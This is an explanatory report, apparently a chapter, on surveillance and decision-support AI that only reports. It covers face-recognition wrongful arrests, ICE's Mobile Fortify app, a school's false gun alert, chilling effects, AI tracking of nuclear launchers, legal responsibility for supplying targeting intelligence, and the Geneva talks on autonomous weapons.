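The judge who reviews a warrant application should be another check, but can only assess what police include in it. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who don't mention the software are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon's lawyers list evidence they allege police left out of their application for a warrant to arrest him. Police had accused Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home.

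In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective worked for the police in Florence, where the Post had already found four arrests made without independent corroboration.

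A judge, however, dismissed Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer in August 2025, because the officer had not immediately known of anything that ruled her out and the victim had picked her from a line-up (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). If a line-up built around a facial recognition match can justify an arrest, police can easily satisfy the rule against relying on a match alone. Detroit agreed in 2024 to stop its officers from seeking a warrant on that combination, and Indiana has passed a similar law.

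### One false match per million

Suppose that software wrongly matches an innocent face only once in a million comparisons. Police run a picture of a thief against a database of 100 million people, with one photograph each. The expected number of false matches is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

If the thief is in the database and the software finds the thief, there are 101 matches, 100 of them wrong, so one picked at random has about a 1 percent chance of being right. If the thief isn't in the database, every match is wrong.

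Real software usually ranks its results, so an officer may see only a few names, and the thief should often be near the top. But somebody always ranks first, even when the thief isn't in the database. Gatlin's public defender complained that the St. Louis system searched only people who had been arrested before and was bound to return one of them.

Looking at the photographs again adds little, because all 100 innocent people look like the thief. Evidence unrelated to their faces is far more useful. If only one in 100 innocent people was in the city on the day of the theft, checking where everyone was would leave about one innocent person and the thief. The chance that a remaining suspect is the thief would rise from 1 percent to about 50 percent. That is still not enough to convict, but it is a much better reason to keep investigating.

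A smaller database produces fewer false matches. The St. Louis system held about 250,000 mug shots, so at a rate of one false match per million comparisons, only about a quarter of searches would produce one. But that rate assumes a clear picture, and the one that supposedly showed Gatlin was far from clear. The Post found that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that nobody had independently tested it under the conditions police use it in.

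### An app that officials call "definitive"

American immigration officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone's face and search for it in government databases. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. If the app made one false match per million images, searching all 200 million would produce about 200 false matches, though some people presumably appear in more than one image.

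Officers at least have the person in front of them and could ask for documents. A privacy document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project also provides for a fingerprint check, but only when the face search finds no match, so a wrong match would not trigger one.

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. According to his account in Common Dreams, an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted the match. In the police cases, officers mostly broke a rule that required them to check a match. Under ICE's reported position, an officer may skip that check, so a mistaken detention would result from following instructions.

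When officers used the app on a detained woman in Oregon, it returned two different names, both wrong, according to a border official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is hard to see how either result could have been definitive.

Many more officers may soon have the technology. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer other agencies, possibly more than a thousand, an app that checks immigration status. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access by June 2026.

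### The alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

The school system uses software called Omnilert to look for guns in its camera images. The company said the lighting on the bag had made it look like a gun. The state's inspector general for education later blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand instead.

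The timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows how the software's mistaken alert led to an armed response even though the human check worked.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
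| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The system had sent the alert to 15 people. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal opened the alert in a text message, zoomed in on Allen's hand and did not see the later message that cancelled it. By the time police set out, the trained reviewers had known for more than ten minutes that there was no gun.

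Sending an alert to more people can therefore make it less safe. Each recipient may catch a mistake, but each can also act on it, and harm can follow if even one of them misses the correction. If 15 people each had an independent 5 percent chance of missing it, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one did. A simple remedy is to send the alert to the reviewers first, and to everyone else only if the reviewers confirm it.

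Most alerts are also false alarms. The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. A principal who sees hundreds of harmless alerts may stop taking them seriously, but the principal at Kenwood mistakenly treated a harmless alert as a real threat.

### People who think someone is watching

Surveillance can change what people do even if no officer looks at the results. Someone who fears that reading about a terrorist group will put them on a list may decide not to read about it. Researchers call this a *chilling effect*. The belief that somebody might use the record is enough to cause it, even without a false match or an arrest.

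The best-known measurements concern June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that they fell by nearly 30 percent after the revelations. The surveillance had been going on for years, so any effect came from people learning about it. But the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably raised interest in terrorism, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney found no similar drop in less sensitive articles, but page counts don't show why readers stayed away.

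Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They had people rate the sensitivity of 282 search terms, then looked at Google searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with the American government fell, but only by a few percent. If fear caused the drop, the effect is real, but it is so much smaller than Penney's figure that neither figure should be taken as the effect of surveillance in general.

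Surveys can record people's reasons only as people report them. In 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed 520 American writers, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers who belong to a free-speech organisation may be unusually worried about it. *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) describes an experiment in which some of 255 participants read a reminder of government monitoring before considering whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The effect was clearest among participants who thought surveillance was justified. After the reminder, they were less willing to express a view they believed was unpopular. The experiment measured what participants said they would do, not what they posted.

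None of these studies involved software that recognises faces or ranks people as suspects. *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), comes closer, combining Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of protests. Good weather usually brings more protests, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This suggests that the technology suppressed unrest, although the study can't show whether people stayed home from fear or police used the systems to stop them. The second would be an ordinary case of a report leading to action.

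Watching can also deter harm. A 2019 review of 40 years of research on security cameras, led by Eric Piza, found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras may keep protesters away as well as thieves.

AI could make the fear of surveillance more reasonable. In 2013 a reader could assume that no analyst would have time to look at their browsing history. That assumption is weaker now that an AI agent can identify the people behind many anonymous accounts for a few dollars each. An AI company's ban on using its models for mass surveillance will reassure only people who know about the ban and believe it covers whoever is watching them.

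Both honest error and misuse can add to a chilling effect. After a false arrest, other people learn to keep away from cameras. A government that wants to silence its critics may publicise its surveillance to deter them, even if the system barely works.

### Finding nuclear missiles

Belief matters in the same way between nuclear powers, with much more at stake. A country deters a nuclear attack by making sure that enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back. Some countries put missiles in hardened silos, whose locations are hard to hide. They may also put missiles on trucks or submarines, which survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are.

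Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this protection is weakening. "Counterforce" means attacking an opponent's weapons instead of its cities. More accurate missiles threaten the silos, while better sensors and faster data processing threaten the trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press modelled surveillance of North Korea's roads and estimated that drones could see a little over half of them from outside its airspace and nearly all of them from inside it. Someone would still have to recognise a launcher on the road and keep track of it.

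A hypothetical truck shows why tracking matters so much. If it drives at speed v for time t after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within a circle of radius v × t. If one warhead disables a truck within a distance r, the attacker needs at least about

(v × t / r)²

warheads to cover the circle. Suppose that the truck drives at 40 km/h and r is 3 km. An hour after the last sighting, the attacker would need about 178 warheads for this one truck. After ten minutes it would need about five, and after two minutes only one. Roads and terrain would change the numbers, but faster reports clearly make an attack more practical without any improvement in the weapons.

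The owner of the truck therefore has reason to worry long before any attack. It might send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis, which makes them harder to hit but also harder to guard. The other side may see the dispersal as preparation for a strike. The owner might also let local commanders launch without fresh orders, or fire as soon as it gets a warning, before checking whether it is false. In the worst case it fires first, because it expects to lose the missiles anyway. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

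Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn (2018) examined these risks in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND study based on workshops with experts on nuclear strategy and AI. They concluded that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040 without controlling any weapons, and that an opponent's beliefs about the technology might matter as much as its performance. The participants disagreed about how likely the necessary progress in AI was, and some worried more that an enemy would trick or hack the software.

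A country that tracks a rival's missiles can't easily correct the rival's exaggerated belief about how well it can find them. To prove that it can't find them, it would have to reveal how its sensors work, which would help the rival hide them. An accurate tracker built purely for defence could still frighten a rival into a more dangerous posture, even if nobody makes a mistake or misuses the software.

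### Could AI really find them all?

To disarm an opponent, an attacker has to find nearly every weapon at the same time. If the chance of finding each launcher is independent of the others, the chance of finding all of them falls quickly as the number of launchers grows.

| Chance of locating each launcher | Chance of locating all 20 | Chance of locating all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
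| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Even a tracker with a 99 percent chance of locating each launcher would probably miss at least one of 100, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. A small arsenal is in more danger because the tracker is more likely to find every launcher. These estimates assume that the tracker finds or misses each launcher independently. The real danger could be lower, because one good decoy might protect every launcher, or higher, because one flaw in the hiding method might expose them all.

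Earlier attempts to hunt mobile missile launchers give some reason for doubt. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Sensors and software are much better now, but so are the ways of hiding launchers.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any state enough confidence to try a disarming strike. Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may even help the side that hides, by improving deception and confusing the other side's software. Software also can't find a submarine in data that contains no trace of it, so someone would first have to place enough sensors in a very large and noisy ocean.

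*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by a group at the Australian National University, was less reassuring. It judged the oceans likely to become transparent by the 2050s, as several kinds of sensor improved together and countermeasures failed to keep up. A submarine can serve for decades, so a government ordering one now has to take such a forecast seriously, even though it may turn out to be wrong. Together, these assessments suggest that a disarming strike against a large arsenal is unlikely to succeed for now, but fear of one could still lead a government to disperse its weapons or launch them early.

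### When seeing more calms a crisis

Better surveillance can also reduce fear. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Spy satellites helped show otherwise, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The arms control agreements of 1972 protected this surveillance by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Some experts in RAND's workshops similarly hoped that AI would make intelligence more accurate and miscalculation less likely.

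Reports can also reduce danger, especially when they cover numbers and preparations. A government that can see that its rival has not fuelled its missiles or moved its bombers has less reason to panic. Treaty inspectors need to know how many launchers exist, and an old photograph may be enough for that, whereas an attacker needs to know where each launcher is now. Countries could try to share counts and protect current positions, but a satellite network that supplies frequent counts may also supply fresh positions, and its owner can't prove that it deletes them.

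Reconnaissance also has to be mutual to calm both sides. If only one country can find the other's missiles, that country may feel safer while the other feels more exposed.

### What human control leaves untouched

Governments have responded to AI mostly by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. In a broader 2022 statement, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

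These promises are worth having. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The warning was false, and if the system had been able to launch missiles itself, his judgement would have come too late.

The 2024 pledge covers only the final decision, so it does not limit software that looks for submarines or mobile launchers. The broader promise of 2022 also allows such software if people remain involved. Neither stops a country from using the results to aim conventional weapons at nuclear forces. Neither gives a leader more time to decide, so a president told that the country's missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes would still have full control over whether to launch them, but only those ten minutes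 to choose.

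## Is the supplier of information responsible for what others do with it?

A civilian who only passes on information in a war can lose their legal protection from attack, and a government that only passes on information can break international law. The consequences depend on how closely the information is tied to a particular attack, what the supplier knows and what the information is for. Most of these rules are older than military AI, but they apply to the people who build, run and rely on report-only systems much as they apply to a human lookout.

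### When informing counts as fighting

An enemy may attack soldiers at almost any time, but civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which lawyers call *direct participation in hostilities*. The treaties don't define the term, so the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance in 2009. *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three conditions for an act to qualify. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things legally protected from attack. It must cause this harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a particular military operation. And it must be designed to cause it in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

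Passing on information can meet all three conditions. The ICRC lists "transmitting tactical targeting information for an attack" among the acts that do enough harm to qualify. At the meetings behind the guidance, experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where soldiers had taken cover so she could show the attackers their positions. Her case depended on how important her information was for carrying out that attack.

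Harm counts as direct only if it follows "in one causal step". It isn't enough for a contribution to be indispensable or to be linked to the harm by an unbroken chain of events. An army can't fight without food, but the people who supply the food take only an indirect part in the fighting.

| What a civilian does | Direct participation, according to the ICRC? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serves as one of several lookouts in an ambush | Yes | The lookout is part of the operation, even if it would have succeeded anyway |
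| Analyses tactical intelligence and sends it to the attackers | Yes | This is also part of the operation |
| Designs weapons | Usually not | It only builds up the ability to do harm |
| Assembles and stores a bomb in a workshop | No, though some lawyers disagree | Planting and detonating the bomb cause the harm |
| Drives a truck without knowing that it contains a bomb | No | The driver is unaware of playing any part |
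| Refuses to act as an informant | No | Failing to help one side is not the same as harming it |

A civilian contractor who sends a truck's coordinates to a crew about to fire is therefore in the same position as the lookout, but the programmer who wrote the truck detector usually isn't. Contractors who retrain a targeting algorithm overnight, as some did for Maven early in the war in Ukraine, are harder to classify. If they are improving the software in general and not preparing a particular attack, they would probably remain protected as civilians under the ICRC's approach.

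The last condition concerns the purpose of the act, so a person's motives rarely matter. Even someone whom an army forces to spot targets can lose protection. But people who have no idea what part they are playing keep their protection. That presumably includes a teenager whose holiday photograph happens to let software locate a missile launcher.

### Ukrainians who report drones

Since 2022, Ukrainian civilians have been able to report incoming missiles and drones through a phone app called ePPO. The user selects the type of threat, points the phone at it and presses a button. The app then sends the phone's position and the direction of the threat to air defence units. It has more than 850,000 verified users, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

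Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, who teach the law of armed conflict, applied the ICRC's conditions to the app in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022). They concluded that someone who reports a threat takes a direct part in hostilities. The report is likely to hamper a Russian attack, and the app is meant for that purpose. They consider the link direct because so little time passes between the report and the shot. In the app's first reported combat use, Ukrainian forces targeted a missile that radar had missed, a few seconds after receiving data from the app.

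DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, sides with lawyers who think that users of such apps take a direct part in hostilities only in exceptional circumstances. DeGroote focuses mainly on e-Enemy, a chatbot that civilians can also use to report troop movements. The disagreement may arise partly because the reports differ. A sighting of a drone overhead helps a crew aim, while a photograph of parked vehicles may only go into a file. *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* notes that e-Enemy also accepts tips on "suspicious" persons. Under the ICRC's guidance, a tip that led only to a civilian's arrest would probably not cause the kind of harm required for direct participation, however serious it was for the person arrested.

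Experts also disagree about how long a user remains a target. Suppose a woman reports one drone on Monday and another on Thursday. According to the ICRC, Russian forces could lawfully attack her only while she was looking for drones or reporting them, and she would regain protection in between. Schmitt and Biggerstaff call this unworkable. In their view, if she made a habit of reporting, Russian forces could lawfully attack her at any time until she clearly stopped. If she stopped but kept the app on her phone, she would bear the risk that Russian forces thought she was still reporting. The app has hundreds of thousands of users, so that approach could expose many people to attack, although Russian forces would still have to identify them.

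Losing protection is not a punishment, and Schmitt and Biggerstaff stress that reporting breaks no international law. The reports also protect civilians, because ePPO uses them to warn people about ten minutes before a threat passes overhead. A report used only to send people to shelters would probably not count as direct participation, since it wouldn't hinder the attack. But the reports also go to air defence, so users can't choose to help only with warnings.

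DeGroote argues that Ukraine has a duty to warn users of the danger, for example with a notice when the app opens, and that e-Enemy has failed to do so. The Lieber Institute's *A State's Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians* (2023) makes a similar case. Users are in danger whichever legal view is correct. The Russian soldier convicted in Ukraine's first war crimes trial had shot a civilian he suspected of reporting his position by phone.

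Software that only reports can also become a lawful target. DeGroote considers e-Enemy a military objective because of the intelligence it gathers, and criticises Ukraine for building it into Diia, the government's app for taxes and passports. An attack on one could disable the other. ePPO is a separate app, though its users verify their identity through Diia.

### When one state helps another

For governments, the main rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under this rule, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful for the helper to commit. The International Court of Justice regards this as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

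Information can count as help. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* gives the example of a boat's location, which the recipient could use to destroy the boat. If the attack is lawful, however, there is no wrongful act to assist. The United States would not breach Article 16 by giving Ukraine coordinates that helped it lawfully hit a Russian ammunition depot.

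Lawyers disagree about what the helping state must know or intend. The article requires knowledge, but the Commission's official commentary requires intent to facilitate the wrongful act. Suppose a government sends an ally the position of a smuggler's boat, hoping for an arrest but expecting a missile. The government is complicit if knowledge is enough, but not if it has to want the killing. Just Security favours a reading on which a government has the necessary intent if it knows what its ally plans and knows that the information will help, whatever it hopes for. Human rights law may set an even lower standard, under which consciously taking the risk would be enough, but this is unsettled.

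The required level of knowledge can decide a case. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had given Bosnian Serb forces considerable military and financial support. It did not hold Serbia complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica, because the evidence did not establish that Serbian leaders knew, when they supplied the help, that genocide was about to happen or under way. But it did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, for which awareness of a serious danger was enough.

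### Britain and the Caribbean boats

For years, British intelligence helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and detain their crews. In September 2025 the American military began blowing up such boats instead. Two months later, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on the boats more than a month earlier (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). CNN's sources said Britain considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit.

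A boat's position was as useful for an arrest as for a missile strike, so Britain's information was no more dangerous in itself than before. But Britain now knew how the United States might use it.

The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and may lawfully kill suspected traffickers. Just Security rejects this because drug trafficking isn't armed violence and the groups don't appear to have organised armed forces. Human rights law therefore applies, and it allows lethal force only when nothing less would stop a grave threat to life. The Coast Guard had regularly stopped suspected traffickers' boats without destroying them. Just Security concluded that after some 20 strikes on these boats, no government sharing intelligence about them could claim ignorance.

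Colombia's president ordered security forces to stop sharing intelligence with the United States until its strikes on boats ended, according to Defense News' *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes* (2025). Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence for strikes. Just Security doubts that even a promise from the United States would do much to lower the legal risk. Human Rights Watch's *Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea* (2025) urged Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands to examine whether sharing intelligence made them complicit.

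The British government has never publicly confirmed the suspension. It did not initially deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces a House of Lords debate from the following day, in which a minister called the lawfulness of the strikes "a matter for the United States". Lord Beamish, who chairs the parliamentary committee on intelligence, would not discuss the case but described the Fulford principles of 2019. He said that under these principles Britain does not share intelligence if it is likely to lead to torture or extrajudicial killing. Parallel Parliament also records another minister saying in December that the British and American foreign ministers had both dismissed the reports.

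Later public statements have not established whether Britain has resumed sharing intelligence. In February 2026 a peer asked whether the reported difficulties over intelligence had been overcome, and the minister claimed not to be familiar with them, according to Westminster Brief. The minister added that Britain still had a liaison officer with the American-led task force on drug trafficking, and that it kept its exchange officers apart from American personnel during specific US operations. In August the Ministry of Defence confirmed that Royal Navy personnel had served on American ships in the Caribbean during the first months of the strikes, but would not disclose their roles or which ships they were on. *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes*, by the research group Action on Armed Violence, acknowledges that this doesn't establish British involvement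 in any attack.

The strikes continued. They had killed 76 people when CNN published its report and 227 by the end of their first year, according to *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026). There is no public evidence that withholding intelligence saved anyone, perhaps because the United States could find enough boats without it. The suspension may still have kept Britain within the law, since Article 16 concerns a state's own contribution. Refusing to share can also put some pressure on an ally. In *Letter to Director Gabbard Regarding Intelligence Sharing*, Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, warned that the United States would be less safe if the killings made its partners less willing to cooperate.

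### What an attacker has to check

A supplier's responsibility doesn't reduce the attacker's. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

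Like Ekelhof, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the debate on autonomous weapons has neglected decision support. They apply this criticism to the duty to take precautions, which includes verifying targets. Drawing on the reported Israeli systems, they argue that errors, cognitive bias and speed can weaken the oversight this duty depends on.

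The duty to verify falls on people, so an officer can't meet it just by pointing to a score on a screen. But the law doesn't forbid relying on software or set a minimum accuracy. The officer's obligations depend on the checks available. If a picture is six weeks old and a drone could take a new one in ten minutes, getting the new picture is feasible unless waiting would put troops in danger or let the target escape. If the software is known to fail in crowded suburbs, anyone using it there needs other evidence.

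A crew under fire may have only seconds to verify a target, but an army planning an offensive can less easily plead lack of time, because it chooses how many targets to attack on the first day. If software saves it an hour of planning, it can use that hour to check targets. By that standard, taking a new picture of the school at Minab was clearly feasible.

The officer who knowingly has the flour truck destroyed breaks a more basic rule, the one against attacking civilian property.

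### Does the attacker's choice clear the supplier?

Moral blame depends less on these legal categories. In a hypothetical case, a developer sells geolocation software to an intelligence agency. An analyst uses it to find a house, and a commander has the house bombed, knowing the man inside is a witness, not a fighter.

One view is that people share responsibility for harm they contribute to and could have foreseen. That includes the commander, the analyst if the agency is known to have killed witnesses before, and the developer if those killings had been in the news when the company signed the contract. But almost every useful tool contributes to some foreseeable harm. A mapmaker, for example, can be sure that some burglar will use the map. The view is plausible only if responsibility also depends on how likely the harm is, how much the tool adds to it and what good the tool does. Selling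 the software to this agency is then much worse than selling it to a mountain rescue team.

The developer and the analyst might reply that the commander made a free choice. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation. On that account, only the commander killed the witness. That seems right, but it doesn't make the other two innocent. If it did, the lookout at a bank robbery could never be guilty, because the robbers also act freely. The law can hold accomplices responsible for helping without showing that they caused the crime.

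The commander's free choice is a better excuse for the supplier when the commander misuses an accurate report than when the report is false. If the software wrongly placed a militant in a house, the commander's choice was not fully informed, and some of the responsibility falls on whoever supplied the false report or failed to check it.

Courts have judged suppliers of dual-use goods before. In 1946 a British military court tried three men from a company that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy, who knew the gas was being used to kill people, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the deliveries. International courts have since applied different tests. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could convict someone who knowingly gave substantial help to a crime, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court requires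 this kind of accomplice to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A developer who knows what the agency does but only wants the money might be guilty under the tribunal's test but not under the statute.

### When many people contribute

The developer, the analyst and the commander can each hold someone else responsible. The developer can claim to have only built a tool, the analyst to have only supplied an address, and the commander to have only acted on what the agency had found. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it.

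In the case of the witness, the main difficulty is proving who knew what. Three people who knowingly help to kill a man can each be fully to blame, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz makes a similar argument in *Complicity* (2000) about the bombing of Dresden. Hardly any individual airman affected how many people died, but each intentionally took part in what they did together.

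The problem is more serious when nobody meant any harm. The developer may not have tested the software enough, the analyst may have skipped a check, and the commander may have rushed. Each lapse could be too small to justify punishment, even if together they kill a family. International law partly fills this gap by holding a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The state may then owe the survivors compensation, but that gives the people involved little reason to be more careful.

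An army could give the developer, analyst and commander more reason to take care by assigning each of them specific duties beforehand. The developer would have to disclose known failures, the analyst to record the age and source of the evidence, and the commander to reject any nomination without that record. If a strike went wrong, an investigator could then check who had failed in their duties, provided the army released the records.

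## Which rules cover AI that only reports?

The laws of war apply to an attack whatever tools the attackers use. Governments and companies have also written rules specifically for AI. Most military AI rules apply only when a machine can use force without a person's approval, so they don't cover software that proposes a target for someone else to attack. Rules on policing, exports and surveillance more often cover software that only finds or watches people.

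### The Geneva talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. For years their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the "GGE on LAWS") has been working out what a set of rules might contain.

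On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a list of elements for such rules, including a description of the weapons they would cover. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under that description, such a system consists of weapons and other technology that work together and can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

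Most of the systems in the table are easy to classify under this wording.

| System | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Armed drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Yes |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Yes |
| Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode | Probably, because it is still capable of firing without approval if someone changes the mode |
| Lavender, with an officer approving each strike | No |
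| Camera network that might send targets to an autonomous drone | Unclear |

Some of the duties the group has drafted would be just as useful for decision support. Under the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should test systems in realistic conditions, teach operators the systems' limits, provide screens people can understand and reduce automation bias. These duties apply only to autonomous weapons, although automation bias is a bigger problem with decision support.

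In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary standards and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules immediately. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

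Even a binding treaty would not cover Lavender if it kept the September wording, and neither would the stricter rules that the Red Cross wants. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because armed groups might acquire or misuse them. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. These rules would bar an army from sending autonomous drones to hunt the people on Lavender's list, but would still let officers use the list to order air strikes.

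### When a sensor feeds a weapon

The camera network's status is unclear because the group changed its wording. In September 2025 delegates were still arguing about whether a weapon had to be able to "identify" a target to count as autonomous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an objection that this requirement would exclude many autonomous weapons. The group kept the word alongside "selecting" and "engaging", so software that only identifies targets is not an autonomous weapon by itself.

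AI that only reports might still be part of a weapon system. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Those drafts would not have covered the station, because the battery can fire without the data. The new draft requires only that the parts operate together and can find and attack a target. In a modern network, one drone's camera may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may confirm what it is and a second drone may attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could cover every sensor that might contribute to an attack. The group's chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

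Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be lawful to use. The article clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether it applies to decision-support software. The ICRC thinks states should review such software if they build it into a weapon or it influences how they use weapons. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, wants states to review it as rigorously as any weapon.

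A review would be a sensible way to discover that a truck detector fails in crowded suburbs. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because reviewers assess whether a system can be used lawfully, and a detector that works well would pass regardless of who planned to use it. The United States and Israel are also not parties to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

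### Three options for decision support

When Blanchard and Bruun published their comparison in June 2025, no international forum was dedicated to rules for decision support. They set out three ways for governments to respond.

Governments could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people work with machines in targeting, and they could build on that work. But the talks have mostly avoided asking which technology a weapon uses, while many worries about decision support are specific to AI, such as the personal data it needs. Decision support also includes software for logistics and for forecasting conflicts, so the talks would have to ignore most of it or take on far more than they could discuss properly.

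A new process could deal with all of these issues, including surveillance and human rights, and could borrow from rules on AI in policing or medicine. It would need time, money and expertise. It might also produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons, since one machine can belong to both categories. For example, an army would not want the rules for a Patriot battery to change each time it switched the battery to a different mode.

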